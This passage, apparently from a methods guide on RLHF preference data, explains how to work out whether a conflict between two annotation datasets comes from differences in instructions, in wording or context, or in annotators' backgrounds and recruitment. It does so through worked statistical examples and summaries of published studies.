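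The task also affects who takes part. LMArena's visitors vote on answers to their own questions, which takes little effort. If the site made them read pages of guidelines first, many would probably leave, and those who stayed would be a different group.

### The two-by-two experiment

An analyst can separate the two effects by having both groups label the same pairs under both sets of instructions. In the invented example, the analyst picks pairs in which one response is clearly more cautious. Half of A's people, chosen at random, receive A's instruction to weigh harmlessness, and the other half receive only B's request to vote for the better response. The analyst divides B's people in the same way, and everyone uses the same interface. The table gives the share who choose the cautious response.

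| | A's instructions | B's instructions | Effect of instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's people | 70% | 52% | 18 points |
| B's people | 64% | 44% | 20 points |
| Effect of people | 6 points | 8 points | |

The original datasets provide only the 70% and 44% figures, which are 26 points apart. Switching from A's instructions to B's lowers the share by 18 points among A's people and 20 among B's, an average of 19. Switching from A's people to B's lowers it by 6 points under A's instructions and 8 under B's, an average of 7. The two averages always add up to the full gap, so instructions account for 19 of the 26 points and people account for 7.

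Those 7 points aren't necessarily a difference in values. A's workers may have spent months weighing harmlessness and may keep doing so when nobody asks them to. In that case the 52% is too high, and part of the 7 points is a lasting effect of the instructions. To avoid this, the analyst can recruit new people from the same source who have never seen A's instructions. Some of the gap may also come from differences in what the groups know, for example about which requests are dangerous.

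The instructions moved B's people by 2 points more than A's. Statisticians call such a difference an interaction. A small one means that the instructions affected both groups about equally, so the averages describe both groups well. A large one makes the averages misleading, as two other possible results show:

| | A's people, A's instructions | A's people, B's instructions | B's people, A's instructions | B's people, B's instructions |
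|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions hide a disagreement | 70% | 68% | 69% | 44% |
| Instructions create a disagreement | 70% | 46% | 48% | 44% |

In both rows, the averages attribute about half of the 26 points to instructions and half to people. But when people follow their own preferences, the groups differ by 24 points in the top row and only 2 in the bottom row. In the top row, A's instructions bring the answers of B's people close to those of A's people. In the bottom row, A's instructions change the answers of A's people but hardly affect those of B's people, who may be ignoring the instructions or reading them differently. An analyst should therefore report all four percentages.

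Interactions can also arise because percentages near 0 or 100 have little room to move. Measuring interactions in log-odds is safer, because a rise from 50% to 60% is then about as large as one from 90% to 93%.

### How many annotators and pairs

With n independent labels in each of the four cells, and shares between about 40% and 70%, the standard error of each average effect is roughly

√(0.24 / n)

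and the standard error of the interaction is twice that. With 400 labels per cell, these are 2.4 and 4.9 points. That is enough to tell a 7-point effect of people from zero, but not a 2-point interaction. An analyst who wanted an 80% chance of detecting the interaction would need about 19,000 labels per cell.

Labels from one person aren't independent, because a cautious person tends to be cautious on every pair. If each person labels k pairs and the correlation between labels from the same person is ρ, the effective number of labels is the total divided by 1 + (k − 1)ρ. Suppose 40 people in each cell label 20 pairs each, and ρ is 0.05. Their 800 labels are equivalent to about 410 independent ones. The four cells together need 160 people and 3,200 labels, which could cover 200 pairs with four labels per pair in each cell.

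Recruiting more people reduces the error more than having each person label more pairs. With 20 people per cell and the same ρ, the standard error would stay above 2.4 points however many pairs they labelled. The number of pairs still matters, because instructions affect some pairs more than others. If the effect has a standard deviation of 20 points across pairs, that variation adds an error of about 1.4 points with 200 pairs and 2.8 with 50.

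### How the question changes the answer

An effect of 19 points seems realistic. In *Judging facts, judging norms* (2023), Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues found effects of similar size with labellers recruited from a single source, Amazon's Mechanical Turk. They invented four rules: a dress code, a school meal policy, a building's rules about dogs, and guidelines for online comments. Each rule prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. Some labellers saw the rule and said whether an item broke it. Others never saw the rule and only said which features were present, and the researchers counted any prohibited feature as a violation. Each setting had 2,000 items, with 20 labellers per item in each condition.

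The factual questions produced more violations in all four settings, although the two methods should give the same result. The difference was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and 15 to 20 points for meals and dogs. It remained when the researchers told the factual labellers how the judgement would be used, such as to decide whether the clothes could be worn in an office or school. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a wrong verdict could harm someone.

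The evidence is weakest for comments, the setting closest to preference data. Only 3.5% of comments received significantly different labels, and a test at the 5% level could flag that many by chance. For meals, the figure was 38% overall and 63% for those that labellers often disagreed on. In all four settings, models trained on the factual labels were worse at predicting people's verdicts, by about as much as if the researchers had added 20 to 40% noise to the training labels.

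HH-RLHF's red-teaming labels are similarly factual: workers said which reply was more harmful, not whether the chatbot should have withheld it.

The level of detail in the instructions also matters. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish descriptive datasets, whose annotators give their own views, from prescriptive ones, whose annotators apply the dataset builder's written standard. They randomly assigned 60 people to three groups of 20, which all labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

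| Question | Guidance | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

People given the short definition agreed with each other no more often than people giving their personal views, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which posts they disagreed on. A brief instruction may therefore leave annotators applying their own views. HH-RLHF's workers, who had to decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, probably did the same.

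The agreement rates and kappas also imply that the rarer of the two labels made up about 20% of answers without detailed guidelines and 17% with them. An analyst who compared only these shares would conclude that the guidelines had almost no effect. In a two-by-two experiment, the analyst should therefore also compare the majority's choice on each pair and the agreement within each cell.

Few studies have varied the instructions for choosing between chatbot responses. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls interface design "more of an art than a science", because researchers haven't thoroughly studied the effects of subtle changes. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested the wording of a preference question, but with a simple driving game. The vehicle loses a point for each move, gains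 one for each coin, and gains 50 for reaching its destination. People compared two short stretches of driving. One vehicle might have collected more points while the other had made better decisions.

Changing only the question moved people's choices towards the criterion the researchers intended, though the effect was significant only for some criteria and some versions of the game. The scoring rules stayed the same, so the goals of the game can't explain the change. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that most chatbot training compares single responses, for which the criteria they tested largely coincide. Their result is more relevant to comparisons of long conversations or of agents partway through a task.

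Treiman and colleagues found in experiments that people changed their judgements when they believed their answers would train an AI system. Some overrode their own view to teach the system a norm. What annotators know about the purpose of the labels is therefore part of the instructions, and a two-by-two experiment should vary it along with the written guidelines.

Analysts could copy the design of *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark for advertising in chatbot responses. Annotators compared the same pairs of advert placements through the same interface, with the adverts labelled in one condition and unlabelled in the other. The researchers also repeatedly split each condition's data into random halves, and overall preferences in the two halves matched closely (reliability was 0.975 for labelled adverts and 0.966 for unlabelled ones). A similar check within each cell would show whether its figures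 are stable enough to compare with those of other cells.

### Choosing and rating

Annotators also answer differently when they score responses separately instead of choosing between them. In *Tailoring Vaccine Messaging with Common-Ground Opinions* (2024), Stureborg, Chen and colleagues had crowdworkers use one of two randomly assigned formats to judge how well chatbots had tailored answers about vaccines to an opinion the reader held. Workers who compared two answers agreed on 57.3% of labels, while those who scored each answer from 1 to 5 agreed on 44.2%.

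Part of the gap comes from ties, which made up 8.5% of direct comparisons and 19.5% of the preferences derived from scores. If people chose at random with those rates of ties and split their other choices evenly, they would agree about 43% of the time when comparing and 36% when scoring. Workers' agreement was therefore about 15 points above chance when comparing and 8 points above when scoring.

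A second round of comparisons reached 73.2% agreement, but for that round Stureborg and colleagues invited back only the most accurate 8% of workers, paid them more and gave them regular feedback. Accuracy meant matching the researchers' answers in a tutorial, so the higher agreement could reflect more careful people, better training or a group that already shared the researchers' standard.

People also use scoring scales differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), aesthetics experts' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 out of 5, and the share of each expert's scores at either end of the scale ranged from 10% to 81%. Comparisons gave somewhat more consistent rankings, but experts still differed in how often they declared a tie, from never to 26% of comparisons.

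Annotators who use a rating scale differently can appear to have different preferences. Suppose a strict annotator gives the better response 55 out of 100 and a lenient one gives the worse response 70. Turning these scores into a preference pair would record the worse response as the winner, even if both annotators would have chosen the better one. This can happen in any dataset that derives preferences from scores that different people gave to the two responses.

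Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, corrects for such habits after training a preference model. For each annotator, the method fits

score = α × (preference model's score) + β

where β is higher for lenient annotators and α is higher for those who spread their scores widely. Estimates from a few ratings are unreliable, so the method moves each annotator's α towards the average:

adjusted α = ω × (annotator's own α) + (1 − ω) × (average α), with ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

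Here τ² is the variance of α between annotators, and V is the uncertainty in this annotator's estimate. An annotator with few ratings has a large V, so their estimate stays close to the average. The method treats β the same way.

For 1,394 PRISM participants, this reduced the typical error in predicted scores by 8.6%, from 25.5 to 23.3 points out of 100. Some of this gain would appear even if the preference model's scores were meaningless, because learning how generously a person scores on average already improves predictions. The share of pairs predicted correctly stayed at 68.3%, because rescaling by a positive α never changes which of two responses scores higher. Differences in how people use a scale therefore can't explain a contradiction between two datasets if each label comes from one person comparing two responses.

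### When one word means two things

Two groups can receive identical instructions and interpret them differently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Asking annotators the same question again won't reveal these differences.

PRISM's participants used the same words to mean different things. In a survey, they described in a few sentences how an AI system should behave. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, sorted the 1,500 answers by the values they mentioned. Truthfulness was the most common, at 49%, but some participants wanted claims backed by experts, others wanted to hear all sides and decide for themselves, and some wanted unpopular views that they thought chatbots suppressed. Some participants who asked for a "helpful" system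 meant a friendly and supportive one, while others meant a useful source of information. Even the two people sorting the answers seem to have differed consistently in what they counted as helpfulness.

The answers averaged only 40 words, and the study didn't test whether people with different definitions preferred different responses. It shows that an instruction to choose the more truthful response is ambiguous, but not how many labels the ambiguity would change.

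Researchers who design tests call this problem differential item functioning. It occurs when a test item works differently for two groups who are alike in what the test should measure. For example, a maths question about baseball scores is harder for pupils who don't know the game, even if they are equally good at maths. The usual check is a logistic regression that compares people with the same overall ability. For preference labels it could be

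log-odds of choosing the supportive reply = β₀ + β₁θ + β₂G + β₃θG

where θ measures how much a person wants supportive replies and G is 0 for one group and 1 for the other.

Suppose librarians (G = 0) and crisis-line volunteers (G = 1) see a message from someone who has failed an exam. One reply explains how to resit it, and the other offers comfort. The annotators choose the more "helpful" reply. They also judge ten similar pairs without the word "helpful", choosing the reply they would want to receive themselves. Each annotator's θ is the number of comforting replies they choose from those ten pairs, minus five.

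Suppose β₀ is −0.85, β₁ is 0.3, β₂ is 1.7 and β₃ is 0. Among people who chose five supportive replies out of ten, 30% of librarians and 70% of volunteers call the comforting reply more helpful. Among people who chose seven, the figures are 44% and 81%. Librarians and volunteers who want the same replies for themselves still give different labels, so "helpful" must mean different things to them. If β₂ were 0 and the volunteers had higher values of θ, the groups would want different replies, and rewording the question wouldn't make their labels agree. A nonzero β₃ would mean the gap between the groups depends on θ.

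The method works only if the items used to measure θ don't share the ambiguity. If all eleven questions had used the word "helpful", the volunteers would have chosen more supportive replies throughout, and the regression would have attributed this to a higher θ and flagged no item. The method also needs many people to judge the same pair, which is rare in preference datasets. With 200 people per group, the standard error of β₂ is about 0.2, so the analyst would easily detect a gap between 30% and 70% but could miss one between 45% and 55%.

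A two-by-two experiment can test whether two groups interpret a word differently. Both groups compare replies under two instructions, one that uses the disputed word and one that spells out a meaning. If the groups' choices differ a lot when they pick the more helpful reply but only a little when they pick the one with more useful information, they probably read "helpful" differently.

### Adding the instruction to the model's input

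An analyst can also give the preference model the instruction along with each pair, and see whether the contradiction disappears. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, provide the theory behind this test. They argue that many labels depend on an unstated context, such as who will read the answer. If z stands for a possible context, the error in the model's score difference for a pair is at most

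Σ p(z) × |Δ_z − Δ̂_z| + Σ |Δ̂_z| × |p(z) − p̂(z)|

Here p(z) is the probability of each context, Δ_z is the true score difference in that context, and hats mark the model's estimates. The left sum measures mistakes about what people prefer in a known context, and the right sum measures mistakes about which context they had in mind.

Suppose annotators are comparing two explanations of why the sky is blue. The technical one scores 2 points higher for a scientist, and the simple one scores 2 points higher for a child. If dataset A's annotators imagine a scientist 80% of the time and a child otherwise, the technical explanation is ahead by 1.2 points on average (0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2). If dataset B's annotators imagine a scientist only 20% of the time, it is behind by 1.2. Their labels conflict even though the two groups agree completely about what suits each reader. A model that learned A's labels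 perfectly would be wrong by 2.4 points on B's, entirely because the two groups imagined scientists and children in different proportions.

Pitis and colleagues tested whether models can use a stated context. They had GPT-4 Turbo write more than 20,000 examples in which changing the context reverses the preferred response. For instance, an essay on pineapple pizza should discuss nutrition under one criterion and economics under another. The context was either a short criterion or a longer scenario. People who judged 100 examples of each type agreed with the intended answers 97% of the time for criteria and 95% for scenarios. The table shows how often models agreed with the intended answers. For the last column, the researchers told the models to prefer bad answers, so a model that obeyed would match LMArena's votes much less than half the time.

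| Model | No context | With criterion | With scenario | LMArena votes, told to prefer bad answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral preference model (7B) | 51% | 87% | 75% | 65% |
| The same model, trained further on such examples | 51% | 99% | 96% | 52% |
| Llama 3 Instruct (70B) | 52% | 93% | 81% | 35% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 90% | 75% | 39% |

Ordinary preference models used the criterion in most cases, but the Mistral model still tended to pick the good answers when told to prefer bad ones. If a contradiction remains after an analyst adds the instruction, the model may not have followed the instruction. These models date from 2024 and newer ones probably follow instructions better, but the analyst should still check that the model responds to an instruction whose effect should be obvious.

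A contradiction may also disappear because the added context reveals the label. When GPT-4 guessed a context for each LMArena pair from the prompt and responses, the further-trained model's accuracy rose only from 77% to 78%. When GPT-4 also saw the vote, and so could include hints of it in the context, accuracy rose to 91%. The analyst should therefore use the instructions annotators actually received, or write the criteria before looking at the labels.

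Training one model on both original datasets, A and B, with their instructions attached wouldn't separate the effect of instructions from the effect of people. All of A's pairs would carry one instruction and all of B's the other, so the model could use the instruction just to identify the dataset. It could then fit both datasets' conflicting labels even if the groups simply wanted different things. The analyst can instead check whether a model trained on neither dataset predicts B's labels better with B's instructions than with A's.

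Labels from the two-by-two experiment allow a stronger test, because each group has labelled under both instructions. In the invented example, a model given only the instruction can learn that the cautious response wins 67% of the time under A's instruction and 48% under B's. If also giving the model the labelling group as an input improves its predictions on new pairs, the groups differ in ways that the instructions don't explain.

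Long guidelines create another difficulty, because different rules apply to different pairs. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that annotators usually don't record which guideline they used for each item, and proposes that they should. A model could then receive the relevant rule instead of the whole document.

Some newer datasets collect criteria from the annotators themselves. For *CoVal* (2026), Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues at OpenAI asked roughly 1,000 people to rank four responses to each prompt, rate criteria from −10 to 10 and add their own. These criteria can conflict. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one participant wanted no moral or religious commentary unless the user asked for it, while another wanted relevant Islamic context. The full dataset keeps such conflicts, but the shorter version removes them, so it is less useful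 for studying disagreement.

Hitzig and colleagues then scored new responses by how well they met the criteria. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring response a little over 60% of the time, and the scores matched the crowd's overall order on about 75% of pairs. If people side with the majority equally often on every pair, these figures imply that even perfect predictions of the majority's choice would match individual choices only about 70% of the time, so much of the error comes from people disagreeing with each other. The test used only three versions of each response, one of which a language model had rewritten to meet more of the criteria, so it is weak evidence about responses that differ in other ways.

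A description of the person judging can also serve as context. Pitis and colleagues invented five user profiles and had GPT-4 Turbo label pairs as each user would. Their fine-tuned model predicted 53% of these labels with no profile, 80% with the profile used to produce them, and 76% with a profile GPT-4 Turbo inferred from 32 of the user's choices. Because GPT-4 Turbo produced the labels for all five users, these figures probably overstate how well a short profile would predict a real person's choices.

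## Testing whether annotators' backgrounds explain the difference

In the invented example's two-by-two experiment, 7 of the 26 points between A and B were due to the people who did the labelling. Perhaps one project recruited more parents, conservatives, or people over 50. Analysts often test whether such groups label differently, but a clear difference between groups may have little to do with the gap between the datasets.

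### A reliable difference that predicts little

An analyst may want to know whether groups differ on average, whether a person's group predicts their label, or whether the mix of groups explains the gap between two datasets. The answers to these questions can be very different, even on the same data.

Suppose two groups each provide 2,000 labels, and the shorter of two responses is preferred in 55% of one group's labels and 45% of the other's. The standard error of the difference is about 1.6 points, so the 10-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. But knowing an annotator's group would raise the accuracy of guessing their choice only from 50% to 55%, and group membership accounts for only 1% of the variance in the labels (0.05² / 0.25).

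The gap between two datasets depends on the groups' shares as well as their preferences. If both datasets contain equal numbers from each group, the groups contribute nothing to the gap, however much they differ. If one dataset comes entirely from the first group and the other entirely from the second, they contribute 10 points. In general,

contribution to the gap = (difference in the group's share) × (difference between the groups)

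A trait that barely helps to predict individuals can still matter here, because a comparison of datasets is a comparison of averages. If a model predicts the average of n labels, its expected squared error is

(error in the predicted average)² + σ² / n

where σ² is the variance of the labels within a group. For a single label in the example, knowing the group reduces the squared error from 0.25 to 0.2475, or by 1%. For the average of 100 labels from the first group, chance contributes about 0.0025, and predicting 50% instead of 55% adds another 0.0025. Knowing the group therefore halves the error.

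### How much backgrounds explain

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, use this formula to explain why earlier studies disagreed about the value of demographic information. They studied three datasets in which many people judged the same text. In DICES, an average of 81 annotators judged the safety of each chatbot conversation. In D3CODE and POPQUORN, about 33 and 9 annotators respectively judged the offensiveness of each text.

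No single trait explained more than 1.7% of the variation in labels for the same item in DICES, 2.6% in POPQUORN and 6.2% in D3CODE. For two equal groups and an evenly split item, these maximums correspond to gaps of 13, 16 and 25 percentage points in how often each group chose a given label. Pairs of annotators who shared a trait agreed at most 3.1 points more often than pairs who didn't. Even this small difference corresponds to a typical gap of about 18 points between groups on the same item, because the difference in agreement equals the average squared gap.

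Wang and colleagues then asked language models to predict the labels. In one version, the models received only the text. In another, they also received the annotator's demographic profile, and in a third, they had to reason about how someone with that profile might react. The table shows averages for models that received instructions but no further training.

| Prediction | Text only | With profile | With profile and reasoning |
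|---|---|---|---|
| One person's label (balanced accuracy) | 58.7% | 58.9% | 58.8% |
| A group's average (correlation) | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| All annotators' average (correlation) | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.54 |

Annotators' profiles made almost no difference to predictions about individuals, and made those predictions slightly worse in models trained for the task. Profiles helped a little in predicting group averages and helped most in predicting the average over all annotators.

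Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to averaging, which removes individual quirks and leaves small demographic effects visible. Averaging does have this effect, but it may not explain the whole gain. Differences between groups partly cancel out in an average over everyone, so profiles should help less there than with group averages. The version without profiles also received the same input for every annotator of an item, while the others received many different profiles. Averaging answers to varied prompts may improve a prediction even if the model knows nothing useful about the groups. The study provides some support for this explanation, because profiles also improved the models' estimates of how the general public would react, which shouldn't depend on the annotator. Shuffling the profiles would show how much of the gain depends on their content.

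Matthias Orlikowski and colleagues earlier found little benefit from demographic information. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), named after the mistake of inferring an individual's behaviour from a group average, they added group-specific components to models of individual annotators and found no significant improvement in predicting toxicity labels. In *Beyond Demographics* (2025), they trained language models on annotators' profiles. This improved predictions, but mostly because a detailed profile can identify a particular annotator, whose habits the model then learns. These results are compatible with those of Wang and colleagues. A developer shouldn't use age and gender to guess what a user wants, but an analyst comparing two datasets still has to check whether their annotators differ in these traits.

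### Ratings and choices by group

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the US and Germany to rate chatbot responses to prompts about gender. Such ratings are closer than offensiveness labels to preference data, which records choices between responses. Each person rated five prompt-response pairs from a shared pool of 1,761, scoring them on five qualities using a five-point scale. The regression included age, gender, ethnicity, politics and country, and allowed for differences between individual raters and items.

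The paper reports, for example, that men rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did. This kind of regression estimates changes in odds, so the percentages are probably changes in the odds of giving a higher rating. The last column shows what each change would mean if half of the comparison group gave a particular rating or higher.

| Group and comparison | Quality | Reported difference | 50% becomes |
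|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women | Toxicity | −18% | 45% |
| Men and women | Stereotypical bias | −20.9% | 44% |
| Conservatives and liberals | Emotional awareness | +27% | 56% |
| Black and White participants | Emotional awareness | +44% | 59% |
| Black and White participants | Sensitivity | +58% | 61% |
| Ages 51–60 and 18–30 | Helpfulness | −40.6% | 37% |

Most of these shifts are between 5 and 11 points, about the size of the gap in the 55/45 example. People within each group also disagreed a lot. For toxicity, Krippendorff's alpha (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants.

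The table shows that some groups rate responses higher than others do, but not that they would choose different responses. If Black participants rated the emotional awareness of every response higher than White participants did by the same amount, both groups would still rank any two responses in the same order. Their preferences differ only if the gap between their ratings depends on the response, for example if one group rates warm replies higher than the other group does but rates cool ones the same.

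Ali and colleagues also trained chatbots on each group's ratings. Those trained on ratings from liberal, White and female participants did 3 to 5 percentage points better on toxicity or emotional awareness than those trained on ratings from conservative, Black and male participants, respectively. The groups' ratings therefore had different effects in training, but this might be only because some groups rated more generously than others, if that changed which responses counted as good examples.

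Zhang and colleagues, who built the Community Alignment dataset, used the polling company YouGov to survey 15,000 people, 3,000 each in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. These people are separate from the dataset's 3,603 annotators. The sample was nationally representative in age, gender, education and region. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for productivity tips, and chose one of four responses to each. Three responses took opposite or balanced positions on a value dimension, such as traditional against secular values, and the fourth was a chatbot's default answer.

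The two main dimensions came from the World Values Survey, where they explain much of the variation between countries. In the chatbot survey, scores were distributed similarly in all five countries, and most of the variation was between people in the same country. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the prompts were too mundane to bring out national differences, since the original dimensions rest on questions about matters such as God, abortion and national pride. An analyst therefore can't assume that French and Indian annotators disagree about a travel recommendation because their countries differ in the World Values Survey.

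Nationality may still matter, though. In the survey, Americans chose the default answer 61% of the time and Indians only 35%, with the other countries in between. The main analysis leaves out all these choices, so it can't explain the 26-point gap. The gap could reflect national tastes, but people also read the responses in different languages, and a default answer may read better in English than in Hindi.

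Leaving out the default response also means that each person's score is based on very few choices. If the two main dimensions had equal numbers of prompts, the average American's score on each came from about three choices. People choosing at random among the other three responses would then have scores with a standard deviation of about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of the variation within countries must therefore be due to chance.

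PRISM records much more about its participants but is less suited to comparing groups, because each prompt was judged only by the person who wrote it. If older participants reward cautious answers more often than younger ones, they may have asked about riskier things. Participants' traits also seem to affect how predictable PRISM's labels are only slightly. When Verhoeven and colleagues modelled how well preference models did on unseen PRISM pairs, all the participant information together contributed about a fifth as much as the identity of the chatbots.

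### A separate slope for each annotator

An analyst can look for differences between people without first dividing them into groups. Movva and colleagues did this for Community Alignment with a mixed-effects model. Their main regression had one coefficient β per feature, shared by all annotators. The mixed-effects model gives each annotator a separate slope for the feature, which is positive if they like it and negative if they dislike it. It assumes that the slopes follow a normal distribution with mean β and standard deviation s, so a large s means that annotators differ a lot in their response to the feature.

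To estimate s, the researchers first fitted a regression for each annotator. The slopes vary both because people differ and because each slope is estimated from a limited number of choices. The standard errors give the size of the second source of variation, so its variance can be subtracted. If the fitted slopes had a standard deviation of 0.50 and a typical standard error of 0.27, s would be √(0.50² − 0.27²), or 0.42.

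This is also the value Movva and colleagues found for responses written in paragraphs instead of lists, by far the most divisive feature in the dataset. Its average slope is −0.37, so annotators generally prefer lists. But zero is 0.88 standard deviations above that average, so if the slopes are normally distributed, almost a fifth of them are positive. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of annotators prefer paragraphs. The same calculation gives the other percentages in the table.

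| Feature | Average slope | s | Share with the opposite preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs instead of lists | −0.37 | 0.42 | 18% |
| Direct, practical suggestions | 0.39 | 0.22 | 4% |
| Sustainability | −0.28 | 0.22 | 10% |
| Cultural or spiritual reflections | −0.26 | 0.21 | 11% |
| Outdoor activities | −0.02 | 0.07 | 39% |

The last row shows that a disagreement can involve many annotators and still be unimportant. An estimated 39% of annotators like outdoor activities, while the average annotator slightly dislikes them. But nearly everyone's slope is so close to zero that the feature hardly affects their choices.

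The 18% is an estimate that assumes a normal distribution, not a count of people. The mean and standard deviation would be the same if 5% of annotators had a strong preference for paragraphs (a slope of 1.46) and the other 95% had the same preference for lists (−0.47). A histogram of the individual slopes, at least for annotators with many labels, would help distinguish the two cases.

The preference seems to persist from one conversation to the next. When the researchers' model learned a person's slope for this feature from up to 16 conversations, it predicted that person's choices in other conversations about 1% better. The researchers also split the annotators with at least 200 annotations into two random halves and estimated s for every feature in each half. The rankings of features by s were similar in the two halves (a correlation of 0.77).

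Movva and colleagues then tested whether slopes differed between groups. The slope for paragraphs varied with age, gender and education. The slope for sustainability varied with politics and country, and the slope for spiritual reflections with politics and education. They report the statistical significance of these differences but not their size. An analyst can measure how much a trait explains by adding it to the model and checking how far s falls. If adding education reduced s for paragraphs from 0.42 to 0.40, education would explain about 9% of the variance in people's slopes.

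Annotators' dislike of irrelevant advice can explain why they marked down sustainability on average, but it can't by itself explain why the penalty varies with their politics. Perhaps people who care about the environment are more willing to see environmental advice as relevant. If so, the penalty reflects some value disagreement as well as a shared dislike of irrelevant answers.

### Reweighting the annotators

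Reweighting shows how much of a gap comes from the mix of groups. In the invented two-by-two experiment, A's people chose the cautious response 61% of the time and B's people 54%, averaged over both sets of instructions. Suppose everyone belongs either to group X, people with children, or to group Y, people without. A's people are 70% X and B's are 30% X. Among A's people, X chooses the cautious response 64% of the time and Y 54%, which gives the overall figure:

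0.7 × 64 + 0.3 × 54 = 61

To give A's people the same mix as B's, the analyst multiplies each label from X by 0.3/0.7, or 0.43, and each label from Y by 0.7/0.3, or 2.33. The average becomes

0.3 × 64 + 0.7 × 54 = 57

The mix of groups therefore explains 4 of the 7 points. The other 3 are the gap between the reweighted 57% and B's actual 54%, so they come from differences between people in the same group. For example, parents in B might choose the cautious response 61% of the time and B's other annotators 51%.

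The analyst should also reweight B's annotators to match A's. If both groups are 3 points lower in B, the split is again 4 points from the mix of annotators and 3 from other causes. If instead B's parents choose the cautious response 64% of the time, like A's, and B's other annotators choose it just under 50% of the time, the split from reweighting B becomes 5.7 points from the mix and 1.3 from other causes. When the two reweightings give different splits, the difference between the datasets is concentrated in one group, and the analyst should report each group's figures separately.

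Chance could explain the other 3 points. Reweighting increases the standard error because it gives a few labels much more weight than the rest. If each cell of the experiment has the equivalent of 400 independent labels, reweighting reduces A's effective total from 800 to about 450. The 3 points then have a standard error of 2.9, so the true value could easily be zero. The 4 points are more certain, with a standard error of 1.5. Four times as many labels would halve both standard errors.

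If the 3 points are real, they may come from the way people joined each project. Parents who take paid annotation work may differ from parents who visit a chatbot website for fun. Community Alignment's annotators in Brazil, France, Italy and India all needed some English to read the instructions and explain their choices, so weighting the Brazilian annotators to match Brazil's age distribution wouldn't make them typical Brazilians. Habits from A's old instruction and differences in knowledge could also contribute.

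The categories may also be too broad. A parent of a toddler and a parent of two adults both count as parents, and the datasets may have different proportions of each. The analyst can add more traits, but the groups quickly become very small. Five yes-or-no traits produce 32 combinations, and reweighting works only if both datasets include people from every combination that matters.

Analysts sometimes avoid this problem by multiplying separate population shares. If 40% of a population is over 50 and half of the population has a degree, this gives 20% for people over 50 with a degree. The true share might be 12% if older people are less likely to have one. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) use such products in *Demographic Pluralism* to weight groups of simulated survey respondents, and point out that this method assumes the traits are independent. An analyst comparing two datasets can count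 the combinations directly if both projects recorded each annotator's traits.

Even the 4 points that reweighting explains may not be caused by having children. Parents may be older, more religious or more likely to have joined on a particular date, and any of these could be the cause.

### Education or recruitment wave

In Community Alignment, one annotator trait is almost impossible to separate from recruitment date. Verhoeven and colleagues studied what made preference models memorise pairs in this dataset and found that annotators' traits were the second most important factor, after how clearly people preferred one response to the other. Most of the traits' effect came from annotators who had at most finished secondary school. The models were much worse at predicting this group's choices on pairs outside the training data.

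The models were not given the annotators' education levels, so they must have been using something in the conversations or the choices. The researchers first compared these annotators' English and topics with those of other annotators and found no real difference. They then found that almost all of these annotators had joined in a second wave of recruitment.

Zhang and colleagues collected the first wave of labels between 10 April and 5 May 2025 and the second between 19 September and 7 October. According to Verhoeven and colleagues, the second wave was meant to increase the proportion of less educated people. The table shows percentages of all annotators in the part of the dataset they studied, about 770 English speakers in the US and India.

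| | Secondary school at most | Some further education | Degree or postgraduate study |
|---|---|---|---|
| First wave | 2% | 6% | 79% |
| Second wave | 13% | 1% | 0% |

The less educated annotators did the work five months later than the others. Their pay differed too, because the recruitment company set hourly rates between $28 and $90 by education and country. Less educated people might have different preferences, but an analyst who had only the education column would probably conclude that they do without seeing these other differences.

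Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the models had memorised the recruitment wave, which they describe as an artefact of how the dataset was built. Their evidence establishes neither this nor an effect of education. Recruitment wave and education have a correlation of about 0.9, so including both in a regression would more than double the standard error of each effect. Separating the two effects depends mainly on about 15 people in the first wave who had no education beyond secondary school and about 8 in the second who did.

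The finding is also about how well the models predicted choices, so it doesn't show what the annotators preferred. The models could have done worse on this group because it wanted different responses, because its labels were less consistent, or because it made up only about 14% of the annotators and the models had less chance to learn its preferences. Showing some pairs to the same people twice would test whether the labels were less consistent, and training on equal amounts of data from each group would test whether the group's small size was the cause.

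Other evidence suggests that education does matter in Community Alignment, at least for style. Movva and colleagues found differences between education levels in data from May 2025, before the second wave began, so the second wave can't explain them. But very few first-wave annotators had stopped at secondary school, so the differences are probably between people with more and less higher education. They don't show what people who stopped at secondary school want.

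Reweighting would make this problem worse. If an analyst raised the share of people with at most secondary education from 14% to 40%, each of their labels would count 2.9 times, and anything unusual about the second wave would be magnified by the same factor. Community Alignment's balanced subsets don't solve this, because they match people on age, gender and ethnicity but not on education.

Recruiting every education level in each wave would have prevented the problem. After the fact, a developer can ask some first-wave annotators to return and label the same pairs as a new group of less educated annotators. If the returning annotators choose as they did before, and the new group still differs from them, the date isn't responsible. Datasets should at least record when and how each annotator joined, so that analysts can check for this problem.

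### From a group difference to a value disagreement

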